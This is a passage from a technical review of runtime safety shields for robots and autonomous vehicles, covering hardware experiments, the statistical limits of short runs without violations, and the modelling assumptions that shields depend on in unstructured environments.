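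Situations with many moving agents have been tested least. The WiFi car had one leader and the quadrotor one target, and none of the six models includes any other moving object as a player with its own choices. Simulations provide little evidence either, since the main grid experiments have only one opponent. Tests use few agents because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of opponents. On a 15-by-9 grid without walls, a robot and one opponent can be in 135², or 18,225, different arrangements. With three opponents there are about 332 million, and with four there are about 45 billion. Shielding several robots that have to coordinate is harder still because, as Könighofer and colleagues point out, most verification problems for distributed systems are undecidable.

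### What the surveys say about physical experiments

None of the surveys gives a count of physical shield experiments. Könighofer and colleagues call the uses in robotics and autonomous driving first steps and cite one paper for each: the surgical arm paper and a 2022 paper on planning for safe human-robot interaction.

Arana-Arexolaleiba, Odriozola Olalde and Zamalloa (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, review different types of shields and their shortcomings. They write that reinforcement learning is promising in simulation but that success in physical applications is "not yet guaranteed". This remark is about reinforcement learning as a whole and explains why they think shields are needed. It is not an assessment of how shields perform on real machines.

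Manganaris and colleagues are more critical, calling the assumption that a discrete abstraction can faithfully represent a robot's surroundings "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". They also note that researchers are moving away from such abstractions towards numerical methods that scale better. Their survey has no separate category for shields and doesn't count hardware trials.

Their criticism concerns methods for proving that a neural network obeys a rule, and such a proof has to cover both the network and its surroundings. It applies only partly to shields, because a shield's safety game leaves out the network but still needs a faithful model of the surroundings.

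The same survey is more favourable about software that monitors a running policy and halts it when something goes wrong. Researchers have used such monitors successfully on physical robots with one and two arms, though most look for informal signs of trouble, such as a situation unlike the training data. Manganaris and colleagues regard monitoring complex robots against precise formal rules as a goal for future research. Spot's safety chip did this in 2023, although its rules covered only named actions.

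Surveys and later papers also disagree about how much the experiments with language-model planners show. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* cites the safety chip among works that demonstrate verifiable safety at a practical cost. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) are more careful in their position paper, *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*. They note that the safety chip assumes its information about the world is correct, and that passing a safety check only shows that an action satisfied one version of the rule, given the evidence available at the time. Their reading fits the Spot experiment better, because Yang and colleagues did not test the assumption that the chip's information is correct.

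Readers can also mistake simulation figures for hardware figures when other papers repeat them. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that RoboGuard cut unsafe plan execution from 92% to below 2.5%. Those numbers come from plans for altered maps, not from the much smaller test on the Jackal.

### Other hardware experiments from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a new hardware experiment in 2025 or 2026 that passes all four tests. Several pass some of them.

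The closest work is by Zoellner and colleagues, whose program uses an automaton to rank the movements that a learned policy proposes. They recorded 130 demonstrations in which a physical UR5e, an industrial arm, picked up a box of crackers, poured from it into one or both of two bowls, and put it down. Camera software tracked the box's position, which supplied the labels for the automaton.

The researchers then gave the arm five LTL tasks. Two required only pouring into a particular bowl. Two added a safety condition, such as never entering an unsafe region or keeping the box upright until it was near the bowl. The last was to keep pouring into the left and right bowls in turn. They ran each of the first four tasks 20 times. They ran the repeating task five times, and the arm completed three full cycles each time.

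This physical test, with 85 runs, is larger than most of the six cases, and it uses an automaton, a learned policy and a real arm. But Zoellner and colleagues didn't compute a shield from a model, and they say their program doesn't guarantee that the robot will satisfy every formula. Only 40 of the runs included one of the added safety conditions.

The simulations also tested how much the optional safety adjustment contributed. On three tasks with an added constraint, it raised the share of runs that completed the task and kept the constraint from an average of 14% to 92.7%. About one run in 14 still failed, which is why the missing guarantee matters.

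Obi and colleagues also report experiments with a physical robot. Their system, SafeGate, attaches a contract to each approved command. The contract lists conditions that must always hold, conditions to check before particular actions, and conditions that stop the robot. A solver checks the plan against the contract. The conditions that must always hold are similar to a safe set, but they come from hazards that a language model identifies and templates that people wrote, rather than from calculating backwards from a disaster. SafeGate therefore also fails the test that a shield be computed from a model.

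The remaining candidates protect robots with geometry or barrier functions instead of automata. *SHIELD* (2025) describes a filter for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 metres tall that weighs about 40 kilograms. The filter models obstacles as cylinders with a radius of 0.3 metres and adjusts the robot's walking speed and direction to avoid them. It worked with two walking controllers, and its developers also tried it outdoors. Despite its name, it has no automaton and no precomputed winning region.

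Tsai and colleagues describe two further systems on a Franka arm, a common research robot, though neither is an automaton-based shield. One restricts the arm's motion more when it is carrying a cup of water than when it is carrying a dry sponge. The other keeps a record of objects that have gone out of view and uses it to check whether an action is safe. Such a record would help an automaton receive correct labels.

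*CarryOn* (2026) has one of the clearest comparisons of a robot with and without a shield. Its policy learned to move a carrot in a workspace without obstacles. When the researchers added an obstacle, the robot completed 0 of 20 runs without touching it when unshielded, and 20 of 20 with a shield that checks the geometry of planned movements.

Like RoboGuard, this shield performed worse in simulation than on the physical robot. The simulated benchmark used a different learned policy and had obstacles and hands to avoid. With the shield, the simulated robot broke the safety rule in 17.2% of episodes, compared with 42.0% under a competing shield, and it completed its task without a violation in only 14.8%. The physical test was easier because it had one task and one added obstacle.

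## What a short run without violations can show

The shielded robot in *CarryOn* completed all 20 runs without touching the obstacle. A robot that touches it in one run out of ten, on average, would have about a 12% chance of doing the same. How much a clean record rules out depends first on the number of separate runs.

### The bound for zero failures

Suppose a robot breaks its rule in each run with probability $p$, independently of the other runs. The probability of $n$ clean runs in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to reject every value of $p$ for which a clean series would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest value that remains solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

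$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, gives the same formula, with bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean runs and 5.8% after 50. These are one-sided bounds, which limit only how high the failure rate could be. After 20 clean runs, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 16.8%, so researchers need to state which kind they use.

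Spot broke no rules in what were probably 40 runs with the safety chip, so the upper bound on its violation rate is 7.2%. That result is compatible with breaking a rule in one errand out of 14. On the Jackal, RoboGuard let no unsafe plan through in 35 requests meant to prompt one, which gives an upper bound of 8.2%.

The Jackal's result also doesn't show that RoboGuard works better on a robot than in simulation, where *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* reports an unsafe rate of 2.3%. If the true rate on the robot were also 2.3%, the probability of no failures in 35 runs would be $0.977^{35}$, or about 44%. At that rate, the researchers would have needed 129 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

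Establishing a low failure rate takes many runs. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs, and a single failure would raise that to about 4,700. At ten minutes per run, including the time to reset the scene, 2,995 runs take about 500 hours. Even 0.1% is not especially low for a household robot, which would break a rule about every 100 days if it ran ten errands a day.

The same arithmetic applies to claims that a shield doesn't interfere with safe tasks. The Jackal completed all ten of its safe tasks with RoboGuard on, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 25.9%. Comparing two success rates takes even more runs. *Physical AI* calculates that reliably distinguishing 60% from 70% requires about 356 independent runs per policy.

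### What counts as one run

The formula assumes independent runs. On Spot, Yang and colleagues probably got nearly the same run twice at each setting, and the Jackal's 35 requests were seven harmful tasks in five wordings each. The bound depends heavily on how one counts such runs:

| Robot | What counts as one run | Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | Each run | 40 | 7.2% |
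| Spot | Each combination of errand and rules | 20 | 13.9% |
| Spot | Each errand | 2 | 77.6% |
| Jackal | Each request | 35 | 8.2% |
| Jackal | Each harmful task | 7 | 34.8% |
| Race car | The training session | 1 | 95% |

The strictest count is too pessimistic, because delivering the same book under two sets of rules tests different things. A common approximation divides the number of runs by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs in the same group. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the Jackal's 35 requests count as about 11.7 independent runs, and the bound is about 23%. The correlation here has to be a guess, because it can't be estimated when every run has the same result.

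The WiFi car and the quadrotor aren't in the table because nobody published how many runs they made. If the quadrotor made only one flight, its bound would be 95%, like the race car's.

Counting time steps instead of runs doesn't solve the problem. *Physical AI* treats even a 1,000-step episode as one trial. The race car's session was also short. Even if all 800 steps were independent, the upper bound on the crash rate would be 0.37% per step, which at ten steps per second allows a crash every 27 seconds on average.

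*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which runs from the same starting condition tended to have the same outcome. Two robot arms had to fold a T-shirt, and the researchers ran each of two learned policies five times from each of five starting conditions. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the conditions and mostly failed from a fourth. Someone who had tried only those three conditions would have recorded 15 clean runs per policy and calculated an upper bound of 18% on the failure rate. Across all five conditions, one of the policies failed in 28% of its runs.

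Results can also change after a laboratory is reorganised. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had run that policy 20 times from four of the starting conditions, and it had succeeded 13 times. After the reorganisation, they ran it eight more times from the same four conditions, and it failed every time. If its success rate had still been 65%, the probability of eight failures in a row would have been about one in 4,400. The researchers had matched the starting positions, but they suspect that the conditions had shifted in some way.

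### Which runs belong in the count

A bound on a failure rate only makes sense for a stated range of conditions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a distribution of environments, which can cover the objects, their positions and the lighting. Its confidence intervals apply to the average over that distribution. Spot's 7.2% therefore applies at most to errands and rules like the ones in the test, in that room. A thousand more deliveries of the same book would lower the bound for that delivery but wouldn't test any new rules.

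The bound also assumes that the team fixed the number of runs in advance. A team that keeps going until it has 20 runs in a row without a violation will eventually get them, even from a robot that fails one run in ten. Sequential tests avoid this problem because they account for early stopping.

Finally, some runs shouldn't count. *RoboFACTS* (2026) is a framework for organising robot trials, developed after software had reported invalid laboratory trials as normal. It counts only trials that meet conditions the researchers declared. In one experiment, this left 3 usable trials out of 14. If all 14 had been free of violations, excluding the other 11 would have raised the bound from 19% to 63%. Such exclusions are fair only if the reasons for them don't depend on the result, since otherwise a team could discard a violation as a faulty trial.

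### The reply from formal methods

Someone who works on formal methods could object that this arithmetic treats the robot as a black box and estimates its failure rate from nothing, even though an absolute shield comes with a proof that no violation can happen inside the model. A violation therefore requires one of the proof's assumptions to fail, and a hardware run is meant to test those assumptions.

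This is a good argument, partly because many assumptions are much easier to test than whole runs. Engineers can record 3,000 network delays in an afternoon, or show an object detector 3,000 labelled images. If each of the six links between the model and the robot fails in at most 0.1% of runs, the robot breaks its rule in at most 0.6% of them. Engineers could support that figure by testing the links separately, without running thousands of complete errands.

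But the argument then depends on the proof's assumptions, and one can calculate how heavily. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior, meaning what one believed beforehand. If every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, Spot's 40 clean runs give an upper bound of 7.0%, almost the same as before. Someone who trusts the proof can use a stronger prior, equivalent to having already seen some number of clean runs. To conclude that Spot's failure rate is below 0.1%, that prior would have to be worth about 2,950 runs. Nearly all of the confidence would then come from believing that the proof's assumptions hold in that room, rather than from the experiment.

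*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) applies this kind of reasoning to an underwater vehicle that inspects and cleans chains. Engineers expect the vehicle never to cause catastrophic damage, so they have no past accidents to count. The paper uses a Bayesian method to estimate the rate of such damage, then uses that estimate in a formal model to check that the probability of mission failure is at most 5%. Others can dispute the prior because it is an explicit part of the calculation.

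The objection is weaker for probabilistic shields. The quadrotor's guarantee allows a violation on at least one axis in up to 2% of flights, even if the model is perfect. Confirming that figure on hardware with 95% confidence would take 149 flights without a violation.

Checks of assumptions are also samples, with the same limits. Suppose a drone's software compares each predicted next state with the measured one and finds no mismatch in 600 steps. Even if the steps are independent, the true mismatch rate could still be 0.5% per step. At that rate, another flight of the same length would have about a 95% chance of at least one mismatch. Likewise, 3,000 images from one kitchen are poor evidence about a different kitchen.

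Engineers also cannot test assumptions they have not thought of. Running the complete system sometimes reveals an assumption that nobody wrote down, which is a reason to keep running it even after every listed assumption has passed its own test.

### Runs that test the shield

A hardware run tests a shield only if the shield has to intervene. When the researchers asked the Jackal directly for harmful tasks, its planner proposed nothing unsafe, even without RoboGuard. Adding those 35 requests to the 35 deliberately prompted ones would give 70 clean runs and lower the bound from 8.2% to 4.2%. But RoboGuard had nothing to block in the added runs, so they show only that its presence did no harm and provide no evidence that it blocks unsafe plans.

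A run can also get a high safety score because the robot never did what the rule covers. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested six policies for pushing a bowl across a table. Their rule was that the gripper must be above a certain height whenever it touches something, and they calculated how far each run was from breaking it. Some runs scored about 80 and others about 0. In the runs near 80, by far the safest by this measure, the robot had missed the bowl completely. The policy that missed most often did so nine times.

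Interventions alone don't show that the shield prevented anything, because a blocked action might have been harmless. Showing prevention requires a comparison without the shield. Evans and colleagues didn't run the untrained policy on the physical car without the shield, so nobody knows how many crashes it prevented. Foam barriers around the track would have made this comparison possible.

The Jackal experiment did include such a comparison, and the effect was large enough for even a small sample to be informative. For matched runs, *Physical AI* suggests McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose results differ. If each harmful task counts as one pair, RoboGuard changed the result from unsafe to safe in all seven pairs. If RoboGuard had no effect, the probability that all seven differences would favour it would be $(1/2)^7$, or 0.8%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that RoboGuard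 stops many unsafe plans, but it doesn't show whether RoboGuard misses one in a hundred or one in ten.

### What researchers should record

A count of violations uses very little of the information in a run. Four further records would make a short test much more useful.

The first is a log of interventions that records the proposed action and the action carried out each time, along with the total number of decisions. Readers could then tell a shield that intervened twice from one that controlled the drone for almost the whole run. The log should also include the time of each intervention, since a hundred interventions in one bend may amount to a single test.

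Researchers should also report near misses. If the WiFi car came within 0.45 metres of its leader in one drive and 0.21 metres in another, it kept the 0.2-metre rule both times, but by 25 centimetres in the first drive and only 1 centimetre in the second. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest calculating these margins automatically with signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that works with measured quantities. It assigns each formula a number that is positive if the run satisfied the formula and negative if it didn't, and the size of the number shows by how much.

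Graded measurements also save work. In *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a sequential test that can use partial progress needed up to 70% fewer runs to compare two policies than standard tests with a fixed number of runs. That result concerns task performance, and a margin can't replace a count of rare accidents, but a series of shrinking margins can reveal a problem before anything breaks.

Differences between predicted and actual next states are the most direct evidence about whether the proof applies to the hardware. A race car's software could record where the model expected the car to be 0.2 seconds later and where it actually was. If the shield allows for an error of 3 centimetres, a largest observed error of 1 centimetre is more reassuring than one of 2.9 centimetres, although both are within the limit. An error of 5 centimetres would show that the model is wrong, even if the car stayed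 on the track.

Last, a report should describe any disturbances the researchers applied and how they compare with what the model allows. For the WiFi car, researchers could add delays of up to two steps, the maximum in the model, where the guarantee should hold. They could then add longer delays to see how the car fails. Good disturbances are difficult to choose, but *Physical AI* describes methods that use a simulator to search for the ones most likely to cause a failure. Engineers could try the worst of these on the real machine, though the search can only find problems that the simulator can represent.

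Most general guidance on robot experiments applies to shields unchanged. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing detailed success criteria beforehand and having someone who didn't write them judge the runs. When three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table, two called it a failure and the third a success. They also advise alternating between policies in one session without telling the evaluator which is running, and reporting the number of runs, the starting conditions and the failures in detail. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar protocol as the field's reference and quotes a warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

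### What longer trials look like

Robots that plan with temporal logic have run for weeks at a time, though without an automaton-based shield over an untrusted controller. In the STRANDS project, wheeled robots checked an office building in England and guided visitors in a care home in Vienna. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports four deployments totalling 104 days, 116 kilometres and 8,444 completed tasks. The longest continuous run lasted 28 days.

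*Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) describes the planning method, which models the building as a graph of places with a probability of success for each connection. Tasks are written in a form of LTL for goals that a robot can reach in finite time. The robots logged whether they got through each connection and how long it took, and the planner used these logs to update its probabilities. These logs are close to the record of predicted and actual next states that a shield experiment needs.

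In one simulated example, a robot has to visit three rooms without entering a spot where it might block a fire exit. The direct route has a 20% chance of ending at that spot, so the planner chooses a detour. Each of the three doors is open with probability 0.9, so the guaranteed success probability is 0.9³, or 72.9%. Checking this number takes a long trial, because almost any result in ten tasks would fit it. In 1,000 independent tasks, the robot should succeed about 729 times, and a result of 650 would show that the model was wrong.

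*Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of these methods, also mentions their use in planning for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks. Such deployments show how much a short test can miss, although they don't test a shield.

When something presses the bumper of a STRANDS robot, the motors cut out and the robot has to ask a passer-by to push it free. In the two deployments of 2015, which covered 68 kilometres, passers-by freed the robot this way 177 times, or about once every 380 metres. If these events had been equally likely at every point, a 130-metre test, roughly the length of the race car's training session, would have had a 71% chance of containing none. They were probably more likely in some places than others, because in that year's office deployment the places where the robot recovered from navigation problems clustered around doors and desks. A test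 in an open corridor could therefore have gone much farther without one.

*AutoInspect* (Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues, 2024) describes running a Spot robot for 49 days at a robotics test facility and for 35 days in the hall of a fusion reactor. A bug in the positioning software appeared only after long operation, when heat had built up and slowed the processor, so a ten-minute demonstration would not have found it. The system didn't use temporal logic, but the fault would matter to any shield that depends on knowing where the robot is.

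Their figures also show why it matters whether exposure is measured in total hours or mission hours. At the test facility, the average time between significant corrections or restarts by a person was 78 hours. But the robot was on missions for only 13 of the 1,176 hours, and people stepped in 13 times, not counting minor cases, or about once per mission hour. At the reactor, people stepped in 6 times in 19.5 hours. Operators adjusted the schedule more often there, which revealed that a program sometimes shut everything down when they reconnected. Staniaszek and colleagues suspect that the same program had caused three restarts at the test facility that they couldn't explain at the time.

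## What stays untested in unstructured environments

An environment is unstructured when engineers can't rely on the conditions that make a finite model possible. They have no complete map and don't know in advance what kinds of objects the robot will meet. The ground may be wet, loose or steep, and the people and vehicles nearby don't stay within known limits. A building site after rain has all of these features, a family kitchen has most of them, and a motion-capture laboratory has none.

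Of the six hardware cases, only the Jackal built its map as it drove, and it did so at cluttered real sites. The other machines mostly worked in places that the researchers had mapped, staged or fitted with tracking cameras.

### Missing and wrong labels

RoboGuard had no rule about a person until that person was on its map, and any shield that reads labels has the same gap.

Detectors also fail intermittently. Könighofer and colleagues give each sensor fault a probability, because they consider it overly optimistic to leave faults out of the model and too pessimistic to assume that sensors always fail. But faults tend to persist. If a camera misses a person in 2% of images, independently each time, the chance of missing them in five images in a row is about 3 in a billion. If it misses them because they are standing against a bright window, however, it may miss them in every image until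 they move. A model that treats faults as independent would make that robot look far safer than it is.

In the Jackal's test, a person appeared on the map partway through a run, but the detector found them. Nobody appears to have tried to make the detector fail on any of the six machines, for instance by dimming the lights or half hiding a person behind a shelf. CORE, the later camera-based system from RoboGuard's laboratory, did have perception errors on a physical Spot, and they caused most of its failures.

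### An uncertain position

The race car located itself with a particle filter, a program that keeps many guesses of the position and favours those that fit the laser scan. The filter needs a correct map, and it can settle on the wrong position if someone has moved the pallets in a warehouse or if a building has two identical corridors. The shield then looks up the wrong entry. The hardware tests did little to test the effect of such errors. The quadrotor and the hot-dog robots relied on motion-capture cameras for their positions, and Evans added position errors only in simulation.

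A shield can account for uncertainty about the robot's state by tracking every state the robot might be in. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) updates this set after each action and observation, and permits an action only if every possible result stays in the winning region.

On the windy drone grid, if the navigation system can't distinguish cell 2B from 3B, the shield permits only north, because flying east is safe from 2B but not from 3B. The drone could then be in 2C, 3C or 4C. There is a building east of 4C, so without a better position fix, north is again the only choice. The drone has to fly past the buildings even if it was actually in 2B. If the navigation system can't distinguish 2A from 3A, the shield has no safe action to permit, although it would have one if the drone were known to be in 2A.

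The computation also grows quickly. The 12 free cells beside the buildings can form 4,095 sets, and each additional cell roughly doubles that number. In the worst case, the time to find a safe strategy grows exponentially with the size of the model, although the solver Carr and colleagues use can handle their examples.

The shielding method needs a list of every move that could happen, but not the moves' probabilities. For a rule that merely forbids something, extra moves on the list only make the shield stricter, but a missing move removes the hard guarantee. In an unstructured environment, getting that list right is the hard part. The evidence also comes from simulation. Learning agents given the list of possible states but no shield still made unsafe choices there, which shows that knowing the possible states isn't enough.

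### Slip, slopes and loads

Evans and colleagues used a model of the race car that includes its slip angle, the angle between where the car points and where it is going, but they reset this angle to zero before every prediction, assuming each time that the car wasn't skidding. At 2 metres per second, the car covers 0.2 metres between steering commands. If it were sliding at 10 degrees to its heading, it would move about 3.5 centimetres sideways in one step and 7 in two, which is more than the roughly 4.5 centimetres that the safety margin leaves next to a wall. The car probably never slid that much at 2 metres per second, so the test probably didn't strain this assumption.

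Downhill slopes also lengthen stopping distances. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared on the flat manages only about 5 down a 10% slope, so its stopping distance from 20 metres per second grows from 33 metres to 40. A heavy load can have a similar effect if the brakes are already working at their limit. Nobody appears to have varied the slope, floor or load on purpose in any of the six cases.

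One remedy is to compute the shield for a range of possible behaviour instead of a single estimate, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do. In a hypothetical example, a robot slips twice in 100 test drives over a patch of gravel, where any slip breaks the safety rule. A shield that allows up to a 5% risk and uses the 2% estimate lets the robot cross. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so a robust shield, which uses the worst value in the interval, blocks the crossing. If the robot slips 20 times in 1,000 drives, the upper end falls to about 3.1%, and the robust shield lets it cross.

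Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this idea in a media-streaming problem, a grid world and a version of *Pac-Man*. The robust shields met the required safety probability, while shields built from single estimates often missed it when samples were scarce. The robust shields were also more cautious and earned less reward until they had plenty of data. In one slippery *Pac-Man* world, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

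The researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action, which is easy in a simulator. A physical robot with nine actions and a grid of 2,000 cells, like one axis of the quadrotor's grid, would have 18,000 combinations. Collecting even 100 samples of each would take 50 hours at ten steps per second, and some samples would have to start with the robot just in front of a wall.

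Samples also can't prove that something never happens. Suppose the model has 10,000 possible moves and the engineers want 95% confidence in all the intervals together. A move that never occurred in 1,000 trials could still have a probability of up to 1.3%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that they know either which moves are possible or the smallest probability a possible move can have. On a building site, a rare event such as a plank giving way could easily be less likely than whatever minimum they chose.

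Other shields revise their model during operation. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes an adaptive shield by Pranger and colleagues that re-estimates probabilities, refines the abstraction and periodically computes a new shield. Until the next update, the robot relies on the old model, which does not account for new conditions such as a first patch of ice. The dynamic shields of Waga and colleagues, which learn their model from past runs, have the same weakness.

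*Online Shielding* proposes computing the shield while the robot moves. A service robot driving down a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the end, so the software can use that time to check the options at the next junction, accounting for everywhere the other robots might have gone by then. This avoids a huge table and allows the surroundings to change between decisions. But the robot needs enough computing power to finish in time, the shield covers only a limited distance ahead, and someone still has to supply a model of how the other robots behave. The test was a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*.

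### Late information

The WiFi car did test the wireless connection under stress, because it ran on a live, congested network. But the test covered only delays within the shield's model, and a robot that drives behind a concrete wall may lose its connection for much longer.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues built shields for robots whose observations arrive up to a fixed number of steps late. Their algorithm first solves the safety game with no delay, then solves it again with one more step of delay each round. If the robot can't stay safe from a state under a short delay, it can't under a longer one either, so the algorithm discards that state before the next round.

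Protecting against delay reduces performance. In a simulated grid, a robot collected treasure while a child chased it. With no delay, the robot collected an average of 42.5 treasures in 2,000 steps, and the shield intervened about 91 times. With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 26.8 and the shield intervened 122 times. The shield kept the robot further from the child's last known position because the child could have moved closer since then.

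Cano Córdoba and colleagues also simulated two cars approaching a crossing in CARLA, a driving simulator. The shield prevented collisions in every scenario they tried, but with longer delays it braked earlier. It also switched on and off several times during a single approach, because it kept preparing for a worst case that didn't happen. The computation grew steeply with the delay, as in their pedestrian scenario. The shield protects the car only up to the chosen maximum delay.

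### A leader that brakes too hard

The limits that a model sets on other vehicles are just as easy to exceed. Take two full-sized cars travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), one behind the other. The follower's shield checks the situation every half second and assumes that both cars can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared. The gap it needs is

$$g = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a_F} - \frac{v^2}{2a_L}$$

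where $v$ is the speed of both cars, $t$ is the half-second reaction time, and $a_F$ and $a_L$ are the braking rates of the follower and the leader. With equal brakes the last two terms cancel, leaving 10 metres. A controller that wants to follow closely will therefore stay just over 10 metres behind.

Now suppose the leader has better tyres and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It stops in 25 metres instead of 33.3, so the follower would have needed a gap of 18.3 metres. Here is what happens from a gap of 10:

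| Time after the leader brakes | Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 10 m |
| 0.5 s | 16 m/s | 20 m/s | 9 m |
| 1.5 s | 8 m/s | 14 m/s | 4 m |
| 2.1 s | 3.2 m/s | 10.4 m/s | 0 m |

After half a second, the shield's model requires a gap of 12 metres at these two speeds, but the car has only 9. This state is outside the winning region, so the shield has no safe action left. It brakes as hard as possible, but the cars still collide at a relative speed of 7.2 metres per second (26 kilometres per hour). The proof is still correct, because it covers only leaders that brake at up to 6 metres per second squared.

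Software that measured the leader's braking would notice the problem after half a second, which is too late here. The measurement would help if the leader had braked that hard earlier in the drive, when the cars were further apart, because the follower could then have switched to a shield computed for stronger brakes. Using a shield computed for 8 metres per second squared from the start would also prevent the crash, but the follower would have to stay 8.3 metres further back on every trip.

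Cano Córdoba and colleagues deliberately assumed weak brakes in their driving models. That is cautious for the shielded car, but if a car in front brakes harder than the model assumes, the shielded car can hit it from behind.

The quadrotor's shield had a similar limitation, since it assumed that the ground vehicle would accelerate at no more than 0.6 metres per second squared. Zhong and colleagues report no flight in which the vehicle exceeded that acceleration.

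### People who don't behave as modelled

A pedestrian's movement is harder to bound than a car's. In the pedestrian model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, a person moves at up to 2 metres per second, so with a delay of 1.5 seconds the shield allows for 3 metres of movement. A person running at 5 metres per second would cover 7.5 metres in that time.

*Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) makes a weaker assumption about human drivers than most models do. It assumes that a driver may do anything, but will brake when that is the only way to be sure of avoiding a crash. Without any such assumption, a robot could hardly move near people. Before the robot car takes each action, the shield computes everywhere the two vehicles could end up if the robot then braked in a straight line while the person braked at least half as hard and steered up to 18 degrees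 either way. The robot may take the action if every outcome is safe until both vehicles are at rest, and otherwise it brakes.

Inala and colleagues simulated merging, crossing an intersection and turning across traffic. With simulated people, the shielded car was always safe and reached its goal faster than a car using a conventional collision-avoiding planner. But they had tuned the shield to be as aggressive as possible while staying safe with those same simulated people, so this result partly follows from the tuning.

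They then let 18 real people drive the other vehicle with a keyboard. The participants were to put safety first but try to reach their goal before the robot. This time the shielded car did have unsafe runs, and the conventional planner was somewhat safer, though slower. Inala and colleagues say that more conservative settings would fix this. They may be right, but the settings would have to suit drivers whom nobody has measured. A keyboard is also an awkward way to brake. The result still shows how misleading simulated people can be, since replacing them with real ones led to unsafe runs even in a simulator.

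None of the six hardware cases included a comparable test. The five volunteers on the WiFi car steered the shielded car, not the leader.

### When no safe action is left

A shield needs a response for states outside its winning region. Könighofer and colleagues suggest either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the least dangerous action available. Narasimhan and colleagues chose the second approach for the WiFi car. *Online Shielding* builds this approach into its rule by judging each action against the safest one. The shield therefore always permits at least one action, even if the safest has a 40% chance of ending in a crash.

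Stopping isn't always safe. A drone can't land on a crowd, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause the crash it was trying to avoid. Even a small robot can do harm by standing still, and one of the seven harmful tasks in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* was to block an emergency exit. When RoboGuard rejects a plan, the robot can usually satisfy the rules by doing nothing, but if it is already standing in the exit, staying there is dangerous.

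Inala and colleagues tried two alternatives to stopping immediately, both with simulated people. In one, a car on a motorway pulled over to the right-most lane and was always safe. In the other, the car wasn't allowed to stop inside an intersection, so it drove through and braked on the far side as its fallback. It never blocked the intersection and took only slightly longer to reach its goal. These fallbacks require more knowledge of the surroundings than braking does, since the car has to know where the intersection ends or whether there is room to pull over.

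In the hardware demonstrations, only the race car had a fallback that kept it moving. Its path follower steered back towards the centre of the track, which works as long as the centre is clear. The other machines could brake, stand still or, in the quadrotor's case, hand control to the safety advisor, but their courses had no traffic approaching from behind.

### Hazards that nobody wrote down

All the remedies so far assume that someone has identified the danger. Carr and colleagues mention switching on a light, which is useful and safe on almost any day but unsafe during a gas leak. A household robot with a rule about lights but none about gas would switch on the light during a leak, and its automaton would record no violation.

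In RoboGuard's simulations, some missed rules involved objects with two uses, such as a hammer, which the language model had to recognise as a possible weapon as well as a tool. A larger list of general rules might catch more of these cases, but a hammer is harmless in most plans, so a rule that banned hammers would also block useful work such as carpentry.

A human expert checked the rules for Spot's safety chip. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that even experts find it easier to check an LTL formula than to write one. They argue that this approach could in principle satisfy the industrial safety standard 61508, although they didn't try to meet it. The expert compares each formula with the English sentence it came from, which reveals mistranslations but not rules that nobody wrote down.

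Hardware runs could reveal hazards that the written rule omits, because the real world contains them even if nobody has listed them. But someone has to recognise the harm when it happens. If the researchers count only violations of the rule, they will record no failure when a robot scalds somebody without breaking it.

### Monitoring the assumptions and adding other protection

Defenders of shields can fairly reply that every safety system depends on assumptions, and that a shield's are unusually easy to find. A neural network trained to follow another car also depends on how hard that car can brake, but nobody can look up the figure in its weights. In the shield, the figure is written explicitly as 6 metres per second squared, so an engineer can dispute it, raise it or measure whether it holds. Könighofer and colleagues list the shield's dependence on its assumptions among the key insights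 of their review.

This reply is a convincing argument for shields over unexplained controllers. Protecting a particular robot, though, requires assumptions specific enough to check and software that compares them with actual conditions early enough for the robot to respond safely. Most of the measurements are simple. Timestamps give the delay, successive distance readings give the leader's braking, and the difference between the predicted and actual position reveals a slippery floor. The University of Houston's drone monitor, which intervenes when a gust pushes a quadrotor off course, shows that this kind of check can work on a laboratory test-bed.

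False alarms are a drawback of monitoring. If a monitor wrongly reports a broken assumption once in 10,000 steps and stops the robot each time, a robot that takes ten steps per second will stop about every 17 minutes. Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but then it will detect real problems later.

The table shows how much of this the six demonstrations included. "None described" means that the researchers don't mention any.

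| Machine | Main assumptions | Checks on those assumptions | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
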